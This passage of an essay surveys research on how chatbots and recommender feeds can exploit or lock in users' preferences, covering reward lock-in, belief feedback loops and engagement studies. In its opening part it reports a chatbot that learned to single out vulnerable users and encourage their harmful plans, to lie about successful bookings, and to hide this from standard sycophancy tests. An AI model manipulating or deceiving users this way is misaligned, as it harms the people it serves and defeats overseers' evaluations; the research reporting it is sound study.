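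In these runs every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value an honest answer. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of vulnerable and other users. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. Most of the vulnerable users' descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

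This kind of behaviour does not show up in averages. The researchers ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the chatbot from the 2% experiment and found no difference from the original model.

They tried two main fixes. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's results on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked. Second, they used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, though no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk people out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to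 go to New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a lie about a booking, which the customer would eventually discover.

The four settings differ in how much they show about changing preferences. In the therapy and political settings, users already had strong wishes or opinions, and the chatbot earned approval by going along with them. In the booking setting, it gave users false beliefs. The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case. There the user is undecided, and if the chatbot persuades them to make the harmful choice, they enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues wrote this reaction into the simulation and admit that it is unrealistic for users in general. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can learn through training to exploit a short-range incentive to influence users where one exists. It is much weaker evidence about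 long-range influence, because training became unstable when the researchers extended the horizon to as many as ten steps, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

Evidence from real people is less dramatic but supports the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings led language models to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers were right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The incident shows that a commercial system can become sycophantic after training on real feedback, but it does not show that the system changed what its users wanted.

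### Do deployed recommenders plan ahead?

A common objection to Russell is that most recommenders in use predict the user's next action and do not plan. The reply, repost and like terms in X's formula, for example, all predict an immediate reaction. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops this objection. It accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do what Russell describes but doubts that current ones do. Making a person more predictable is slow and difficult. The gain would probably be tiny compared with that from showing people what they will click on today, and random variation would obscure it.

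One person who replied to the post suggests telling the two explanations apart by asking whether training would still produce a recommender that promotes extreme political content if that content did not make anyone more predictable. They guess that it would, because such content gets clicks straight away. If so, the recommender's behaviour doesn't depend on the incentive that Russell described, and any radicalisation is a side effect.

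The objection is right about systems that look only one step ahead, but such systems can be hard to identify. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 ranked videos by how long it expected the user's whole session to last. A system like this only estimates the total viewing time that will follow each video and picks the video with the highest estimate. But that total depends on everything the user and the system do afterwards, so the estimate for a video that puts the user in the mood for five more includes the time spent on all five. The company then retrains the system on the resulting sessions, which improves its estimates and changes its choices again. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, repeating this leads to the same policy as explicit planning. They suggest thinking of such a system's horizon as the longest period covered by any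 measure it optimises.

These conditions are demanding because the estimates have to be accurate and the users' surroundings stable. Real platforms also filter and reorder what the system selects, and it is unknown how much this weakens the effect. A horizon of one session is also much shorter than the years over which someone's politics might change. A measure such as whether people still use the product months later would be closer to that timescale, and some companies have trained for retention directly. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on using reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, to increase retention on a very large short-video service.

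Companies may also extend the horizon by testing several versions of a platform's ranking for months and keeping the one with the best retention. This is roughly what the outer layer did in Krueger and colleagues' experiment. No version has to plan, because the company's choice favours any version that happened to make its users easier to retain. Nobody has shown that this has produced a recommender that changes preferences, but the next-click objection does not rule it out.

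### Have users changed?

Even a system that acts on an influence incentive may fail to change anyone, and clicks are poor evidence that it has succeeded. According to the forum post, a recommender can gain by introducing people to a channel whose later videos they will predictably watch, which gives them new information without necessarily changing what they want. The dynamic-reward model does not by itself distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in preferences, because its θ includes both.

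Some of the most relevant evidence comes from studies of AI companionship that followed people over time. Gausen described them in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants came to seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and attachment was strongest when the AI's behaviour was moderately, rather than extremely, relationship-seeking. Training a system to maximise how often people return would reward this growing demand, whether or not they enjoyed the conversations. Gausen suspects that training on short-term preferences may select for features that seem beneficial at first and harm people later. The studies support the claim that people can change in a way that training for return visits would reward. They do not show that such training led systems to cause the change, which would require comparing systems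 that differ only in what their developers trained them to maximise.

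## The case that serving present preferences faithfully is itself a risk

Suppose developers solved the problem Russell described and built AI systems that measured people's preferences accurately and never changed them. Such systems could still make the future worse if the preferences contain serious mistakes. AI would give people more power to act on those mistakes and might also make them harder to correct.

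Barnett, who compared AI to wealth, used meat eating to illustrate the first danger. Many people who eat meat dislike the thought of animals suffering, but not enough to give up meat. An AI that served them well would find them better, cheaper meat. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-run future, points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year.

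Barnett's other example is AI systems that can suffer. If they turned out to be more productive or cheaper to train, people would have a selfish reason to build them. He thought this at least somewhat likely. He accepted that technology might one day let people have what they want without causing suffering, but saw no guarantee that it would. In both examples the AI does what its users want, and the harm falls on beings whose preferences it doesn't serve.

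### Moral progress and changing preferences

The second danger is that mistakes last longer. Suppose that in 1800 someone had built an AI that served whoever could pay for it. It would have helped slaveholders run their plantations and found them well-argued books in defence of slavery. Slavery and the subjection of women became unacceptable partly because many people came to want something different from what their parents had wanted. If AI had kept everyone's preferences as they were in 1800, those changes might never have happened.

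Some of the forces behind such changes could weaken. Groups that suffered discrimination won rights partly by arguing, protesting and striking. Chickens can't do that, and Forethought worries that companies could design digital minds that never complain. Another force is the replacement of one generation by the next. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances mostly because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that morality may work similarly. If so, moral progress could slow once people live much longer or can choose the values of the beings that succeed them.

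One objection is that we call these changes progress because they produced the values we now judge by. Forethought takes this seriously and adds that modern values might have been less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China. If future changes are as likely to be bad as good, freezing today's values loses nothing on average. Someone who values democracy might even want to freeze it rather than risk a fascist government later.

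This objection works against anyone who expects values to improve by themselves. It is weaker against the case for keeping mistakes correctable, which requires only that some present values are badly wrong and that people have some ability to find out which. But people who are free to correct bad values can also abandon good ones, so the argument from moral progress doesn't show that more change is always better.

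### Keeping Bob as he is

An AI system can have a reason to prevent change even if nobody wants it to. The real-time objective in the dynamic-reward model scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. Carroll and colleagues also examine an initial-reward objective, which scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

U_IR = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), added up over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

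The only change is from θₜ to θ₀. This looks like a good way to stop a system from making people easier to please, because the changed person's approval no longer counts. It also resembles the common practice of training an AI system against a fixed reward model.

If Bob starts out in his natural condition, the objective works well, because the best policy is always to leave him alone. But if the system first meets Bob when he believes in conspiracy theories, he values each new one at +100 and being left alone at −100, so the best policy is to show him one at every step, for a total of 1,000. If Bob loses interest one day, perhaps after a talk with a friend, the objective still counts the next theory as +100 even though he now hates it. The system therefore does best by turning him back into a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

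With these scores, the real-time objective would usually turn Bob back into a believer too, because he is easier to please as one. Changing one number would make the two objectives favour different actions. Suppose that Bob, once free of conspiracy theories, would give +1,000 to every step at which the system left him alone. The real-time objective would then favour leaving him alone, while the initial-reward objective would still favour keeping him a believer, because it doesn't count his new contentment.

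Carroll and colleagues give a more realistic example, involving a therapy chatbot. Developers record what a user called Charlie approves of, then train the chatbot in simulated conversations to maximise his recorded approval. If Charlie approved of some unhealthy ways of thinking at the time, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it. This is a thought experiment, but it shows how a personalised assistant could hold someone back without misreading his preferences.

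Updating the record of Charlie's preferences from time to time might not help. If the chatbot has kept him thinking the same way, he will approve of the same things when asked again. The developers would see a satisfied user with stable preferences, just as they would if the chatbot had served him well.

However, keeping the objective fixed doesn't always keep the person's preferences from changing. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet. The initial-reward objective favours encouraging him, but once he lives as a poet he dislikes it and scores every further step at −10. The system keeps encouraging him because it still optimises for his original preferences.

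One alternative is to score each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the AI had done nothing. Bob returns to his natural condition once left alone, so if he currently believes in conspiracy theories, the best policy under this objective is to show him one more, which he wants at that moment, and then stop. This approach requires estimating how a person would have developed without the AI, which is hard once most people use AI every day. Carroll and colleagues add that it gives up the chance for AI to help people improve more than they would have on their own.

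### How a feedback loop could fix beliefs

Bob's system needs an objective that looks ahead, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how beliefs and values can become fixed without any planning. Language models learn opinions from what people write and how they rate the models' answers. The models pass these opinions on to users, and later versions learn from users who have already heard them. Unlike the perfectly neutral system imagined at the start, this loop changes people, but it does so by strengthening views they already hold.

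Their formal model describes a group of people trying to estimate an unknown number. At each step, everyone makes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains some random error. An AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. People treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told it. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become overconfident, and the AI's next report passes that overconfidence back to them.

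Whether this does lasting damage depends on a simple condition:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of human users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's belief. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own.

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence is multiplied on each trip from the AI to the users and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, it is 0.25, so repeated opinions lose weight and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4. Early opinions then return with four times the weight after every round trip, while new measurements add evidence at a constant rate and soon hardly matter, so random errors in the first few measurements decide what everyone believes. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group has no chance of settling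 on the exact truth. All 15 of their numerical runs with a factor of 1.1 settled on a wrong value.

The proof doesn't establish how wrong the group will be, and an average of many early measurements could come fairly close to the truth. The users in the model never talk to one another, and the AI has no evidence of its own, whereas real systems can run code or look things up. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that independent sources of ability and human fact-checking work against lock-in, and that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. They argue that giving everyone a personalised chatbot would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But their formula implies that small ones are harder to form. With a single user, the condition holds only if the user or the AI trusts the other's belief more than its own.

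The analogy with measurement is looser for values. If there is no fact about how much weight to give liberty, there is no equivalent of the unknown number, so it is unclear what it would mean for a value to be "false". But a society could still settle early on a harmful value and grow steadily more confident in it.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, play people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert that summarised all their opinions for them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group's opinions ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. In one case, opinions started in two opposed camps averaging about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9. Averaging would have left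 them near the middle, so the language models' own tendencies probably contributed. The researchers also told the simulated people how far to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence about the topics.

They looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out the 2.5% most closely connected with morality, politics or religion, and measured how diverse these were on a scale from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

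Diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with data. The researchers then looked at the most active 1% of users, controlling for differences between individuals and for the passage of time. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

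Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version of a chatbot might also change what people use it for, and the subjects they raise are a poor guide to their values. Someone who stops asking about religion may be as religious as before. An experiment that randomly assigned people to models with and without recent user data would be much more informative.

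### How long lock-in could last

The longest-range forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and institutions that competently pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their successors have different ideas. According to *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a dominant government could avoid this drift by training an AGI to enforce a constitution, keeping copies in many places, and periodically loading the original to check that the working versions still had the same goals.

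Individual choices could also cause lock-in. Forethought imagines a future where people can edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot might ask for unshakeable faith, and social pressure might lead others to make their rejection of some unpopular view permanent. An AI that carried out these requests would serve people's present preferences exactly, and because it did, they would never want to undo the changes.

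Forethought argues that even if no set of values has ever lasted that long, the past may be a poor guide, because a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it drops into a slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but not that this one will. Those who wanted a permanent constitution would need AGI that reliably does what they intend, no rivals strong enough to interfere, and the will to bind themselves as well as everyone else.

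### Do selfish wants run out?

If people keep control of AI and can still change their minds, the future depends heavily on what they do with their wealth. The computer engineer Wei Dai, a reader of Barnett's, challenged him on this, asking what selfish consumption could look like after a million years of technological progress. Dai suggested that if each person owned a large part of a solar system, less than 1% of it might satisfy 99% of their selfish desires. Moral projects would then receive most of the rest.

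A small example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that someone who spends c dollars on herself and g dollars on moral projects gets satisfaction equal to

ln(c) + g / 1,000,000

An extra dollar spent on herself adds 1/c to her utility, where c is the amount she already spends on herself, so each dollar adds less than the last. An extra dollar for moral projects always adds one millionth. She will therefore spend her first million on herself and everything after that on moral projects. With $500,000 she looks completely selfish, but with $1 billion she gives away 99.9%. Barnett's household figures can't rule this out, because they describe people who may not yet be rich enough for their behaviour to change.

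The very rich provide a partial test. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that would earn $800 billion a year. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that amount. They may be saving to give more later, but so far their behaviour looks much more like Barnett's forecast than like the example above.

Selfish desires may also have no limit. Forethought notes that a person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want more galaxies than a rival has. Dai also worried about status symbols. A desire that keeps growing with resources isn't necessarily good. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes a hypothetical man whose fondest wish is to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure. While he can't do this, he behaves much like anyone else. If a powerful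 AI adopted his values, this wish would determine almost everything that happened.

This makes serving present preferences riskier than it appears from the household figures. People's purchases today mostly reflect wants that a moderate amount of money can satisfy. The wants that would matter most in a very rich future hardly affect anyone's behaviour now, so people have had little reason to examine them.

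Barnett expects ordinary consumers to shape the future more than moral thinkers do, because consumers decide what the economy produces and most have little interest in changing their preferences through philosophy. Dai was less worried about selfishness than about moral and philosophical mistakes, and found the way most people form their moral views frightening. Both could be right, since consumers who seldom examine their values could spend heavily on themselves and give the rest of their money to a misguided cause.

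### Would people agree after reflection?

*Convergence and Compromise* argues that careful thought is unlikely to lead everyone to the same good values. If it did, people with AI advisers might eventually reach them. People with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health and wealth, but mainly because these are useful for almost any purpose. As technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more directly, those aims will diverge. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might contain few meaningful preferences, which would make it a poor life by the standards of someone who thinks wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same place in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles.

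People may not converge on the same values, whether or not morality is objective. If there are moral truths, Forethought thinks most people would probably find them strange, and people might learn them without wanting to act on them, or avoid learning them at all. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

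Forethought is more hopeful about bargaining. If it cost little to prevent AI systems from suffering, the minority of people who cared about this could pay everyone else to do it, even if nobody else changed their mind. This might solve the problem in Barnett's second example, but only if power is spread widely enough for that minority to have something to offer. Bargaining also invites threats, since someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort concessions from someone who does.

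### Preferences for learning and reflection

A defender of present preferences can argue that the worry assumes too narrow an idea of what people want. Many people want to learn, to hear good objections and to find out if they are wrong. The initial-reward objective can account for this, because a person's initial preferences can include a preference for changing in certain ways. Charlie presumably came to therapy because he wanted to change. If the developers had recorded that wish along with his approval of particular replies, the objective would have given the chatbot a reason to help him question his habits.

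This is a good answer for people in whom such wishes are strong enough to outweigh more immediate wants. But someone who wishes to reflect may still choose a comforting reply many times a day, and a system that learns from each choice separately will give the wish to reflect little weight. Some people want the opposite. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob the believer wants the system to keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he stops believing in them.

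People who do want to reflect on their values often want to do so within limits. Forethought observes that politicians choose advisers who share their general outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. It also gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of moral thought, this person might conclude that their partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's and that the money should go elsewhere. Even if they expected to reach that conclusion, few people would let it decide what they buy today. Some researchers have proposed that AI should serve what people would want after ideal reflection, but most people might not recognise the result as what they want.

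The answer is weakest for people who have no say. A slaveholder in 1800 could have been curious and fond of argument, and an AI could have served his curiosity for years without bringing him the testimony of the people he enslaved. They needed the power to make him listen, more than they needed him to reflect further.

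## Does engagement measure what people want?

The amplifier view holds for feeds only if Ruth's clicks reflect what she wants. If they partly reflect habit or temptation, a feed that maximises clicks will cater to those too, however accurately it predicts what she will click.

A charity that ran a feed purely for Ruth's benefit would still need to find out what benefits her, and her clicks would be most of its evidence. Its feed would therefore have a problem similar to the one critics often blame on advertising.

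### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies a platform much like that charity. Its only aim is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take them away.

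Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves. The impulsive self reacts to one item at a time, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. The reflective self compares the value of the items with what else she could be doing. It decides whether to open the app, but once she is watching, it can make her leave only after an item that didn't appeal to the impulsive self. The researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a philosophical choice as much as a modelling one.

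Suppose Ruth is watching short videos. Four numbers describe her session:

- v is the average value of a video to her reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each video, that her reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that a video appeals to her impulsive self.

On average, the session then has these results:

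videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants to watch. The second covers those she watches after she has had enough, when she gets nothing from each video and loses W. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, she wants five videos on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform finds videos that are harder to stop watching.

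| Chance that a video appeals to the impulsive self (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five in six) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

In the platform's data, her viewing doubles and then stops completely. Kleinberg and colleagues link this pattern to heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. They prove that if a platform can change only p, maximising viewing leaves the user with no net benefit.

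Viewing can also rise because the videos are better for her. If the platform kept p at zero and found videos that held her reflective interest for longer, raising q to 0.875, she would watch eight videos and gain 8. Someone who knew only that her sessions had grown from five videos to eight couldn't tell whether her benefit had risen to 8 or fallen to 2.

Videos that appeal to the impulsive self may also be better videos. Suppose v = 2 + p. When p is 0.5, Ruth watches six videos and gains 6.5, but when p is 0.9, she watches fourteen and gains only 0.5. Engagement is then a good guide up to a point, but we can't tell where that point is from the length of her sessions.

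### Self-control and screen time

The model assumes that Ruth can foresee how much a visit will benefit her. Real users have less foresight. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which people consistently underestimated how much they would use social media. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could also use the app to set daily limits, which took effect the next day.

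Setting a limit was optional, but 89% of the people who had the tool set one, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who always used an app exactly as much as they wanted would have little reason to pay for software that locks them out of it.

The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly a habit. A habit isn't necessarily bad, since Stigler and Becker's music lover also listens more because of past listening. But it makes a lack of self-control more harmful, because overuse today leads to more use later. Allcott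 and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that, without self-control problems, participants would have used the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction.

Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% said at the start that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Minutes of use may therefore measure some people's wishes quite well and other people's badly, and a platform that tracks only minutes can't tell the two groups apart.

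A product can be valuable even if people overuse it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause a loss of about $20 billion a year in the United States. Estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

Experiments found small benefits from giving up a platform altogether. Four weeks without Facebook improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations in a 2020 study, and five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05 in a 2025 study. The 31% estimate is uncertain because it comes from volunteers whom the researchers guided through setting their limits, and because short videos have spread widely since 2020.

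### What Twitter's ranking chose

Time spent is a crude measure, because a feed could keep people too long while still choosing the posts they most want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking chose such posts, using 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

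Tweets selected by Twitter's ranking expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets (by 0.27) and thought worse of those opponents (by 0.17). For political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. The comparison controls for whom people follow, so their choice of angry accounts can't explain these differences.

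The survey also asked whether users wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological political tweets (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The ranking was better at holding people's attention than at finding what they said they wanted.

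A defender of engagement could reply that people enjoy a political fight but don't like to admit it, and the survey can't rule this out. But the answers don't look especially high-minded. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, the new top ten contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's selection. Its tweets were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because fewer came from the other political side or attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common.

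Ranking by stated preferences might therefore give Ruth a calmer feed that also protects her from disagreement. Milli and colleagues could largely avoid this by breaking ties between equally rated tweets according to how hostile they were. That solution relies on the designers' view of what is good for people, as well as on what users said. The pool held only about twenty tweets, half of them from Twitter's ranking, so it may have included few polite posts from opponents. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats.

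### Other people's clicks

Ruth's feed also draws on other people's reactions. An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, suggests how much this can matter. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how researchers randomly gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third was designed to reduce the influence of extreme users and very frequent posters.

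The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. For political posts alone, *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) puts the increase after the election at 57.3%. Yet hardly anyone in the study interacted with the divisive posts, and people on the engagement feed didn't post, like or share significantly more than the others. According to Kellogg Insight, small groups produce most of the extreme content and most of the engagement with it. A feed that pools everyone's reactions may therefore mainly serve those groups' preferences, even if each person's clicks perfectly reflect what that person wants.

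After the election, people whose feed reduced the influence of extreme users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The engagement feed also made people see their network as more hostile to the other party and made them worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts. Bluesky's users lean left, and two months is too short to show whether feeds have lasting effects on attitudes.

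### Hiding hostile posts

If hostile posts hold people's attention, hiding them should reduce engagement. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) found that it did, in an experiment with 742 people recruited to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid rude or disrespectful text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, removing about 7% of posts, comments and replies. The group's time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, and an index of engagement on all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The group spent more time on other sites, such as Reddit, and the toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

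Hostility doesn't always have a measurable effect on engagement. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that changed how much partisan hostility X users saw. The usual measures of engagement did not change significantly.

If people's choices reveal what they prefer, then those who use Facebook less after hostile posts are removed from their feeds are worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues examined this in a survey of 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra by doing so.

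The survey also measured how much people would need to be paid to read similar posts later. There was weak evidence that they wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one. Swearing made no clear difference to the amount, and people found a post with swearing more entertaining than a similar one without it. People can therefore click out of curiosity whether the experience is unpleasant or enjoyable. The revised May 2026 abstract of *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* still includes the finding about curiosity, but not the earlier claim that engagement and welfare can diverge.

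A later experiment suggests that hostile posts do more than attract attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit and hid toxic posts from some of them for six weeks. In that group, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding a similar share of harmless content had no such effect on symptoms.

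The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers rather than from large accounts or organisations. The researchers think that hiding a friend's angry post also hides what the friend cares about and is arguing over. If so, some of what draws people to hostile posts is valuable, and a platform that treated every click on one as a lapse of self-control would make a different mistake about what its users want.

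### Using an app and wishing it did not exist

Even someone with perfect self-control might use a platform only because everyone around her does. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call a product a trap if people feel pressure to use it because others do, but would prefer that it didn't exist. In an experiment to look for such traps, they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. They made real offers based on some of the answers, which gave the students a financial reason to answer honestly.

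TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to give up the app while everyone else kept it. The figure fell to $39 when they knew that the researchers would also ask the other participants at their university to quit. But they would have paid an average of $24 to have the app removed for all the participants at their university, including themselves. Instagram users wanted $47 and $37 in the first two cases and would have paid $6 in the third.

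These answers don't contradict each other. A student who opens TikTok every day shows that she prefers having it to being the one person without it, but not whether she is glad it exists. Users who wished they could remove a platform for everyone gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying on it. For comparison, the researchers also asked about Maps, an app with no social side, and only 5% of the students wanted a world without it.

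The measured size of the trap depends on which question users are asked. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on their campus for those four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% put a negative value on having the app on campus, while 57% said they would prefer a world without it. Students may feel more pressure to join in than older people do, and Bursztyn and colleagues call for research on the wider population.

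### When choices are the better guide

In some settings, what people do is a better guide to what they want than what they say. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this with AI agents that chose between lotteries on people's behalf. Each of 267 American adults chose from 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions describing their preferences. One AI agent received the choices and another received the instructions. Each agent then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

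The agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time. The agent with the written instructions was right 71% of the time, and the agent with the past choices 74%. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as the choices were not too easy.

The participants' main difficulty was putting their preferences into words. When an AI model read someone's choices and wrote the instructions for them, accuracy rose to 73%. Using choices instead of people's own instructions helped most when their preferences were hard to describe by a simple rule. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Standard economic theory treats that as inconsistent, since the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. People also had little idea which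 agent predicted them better. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the right one, which is not significantly more than chance.

This result is compatible with the evidence against engagement because choosing between lotteries differs from using a feed. The participants considered one pair at a time, with the average payment and other facts in front of them, and choosing one lottery didn't draw them into the next. In the two-selves model, this corresponds to a p close to zero, where behaviour is a good guide to what the reflective self wants. The participants also had no need to copy their friends' choices.

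Ellis and Huang also counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person later chose. That is reasonable for lotteries, but it means the experiment couldn't detect a gap between what people choose and what they want. A similar test on Ruth's feed would count an agent as correct if it predicted her clicks on outrage. They leave to future research the cases where people give too much weight to immediate rewards, and note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in those cases.

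The two kinds of study also collected different kinds of statement. Ellis and Huang asked people to write general instructions for choices they had not seen, whereas Milli and colleagues asked whether a particular tweet was the sort they wanted. Ruth might be unable to describe good journalism in a paragraph but still know, after reading an article, that she wants more like it.

Some of the evidence against engagement comes from behaviour, such as the limits people set on their phones and the prices students named when real money was at stake. These choices reveal preferences too, and they often conflict with what the same people do while scrolling. Anyone who wants to learn from behaviour therefore has to decide which behaviour to trust. There is a good case for giving more weight to choices that people make in advance, knowing the alternatives, and less to reactions that a system has selected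 content to produce. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a feed to a host who can engineer each chip to make the guest eat as much as possible. As a feed gets better at keeping people scrolling, their scrolling reveals less about whether they wanted more.

AI agents that see both a user's choices and their instructions already have to weigh one against the other. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5, the model in Ellis and Huang's main experiment, followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Even an agent that weighed them perfectly could serve only the preferences its user can act on. An agent managing a student's apps could correctly conclude that she wants to keep TikTok while her classmates have it, but it couldn't remove TikTok from the whole campus, even if she would prefer that.

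## Do ranked feeds change what people think and want?

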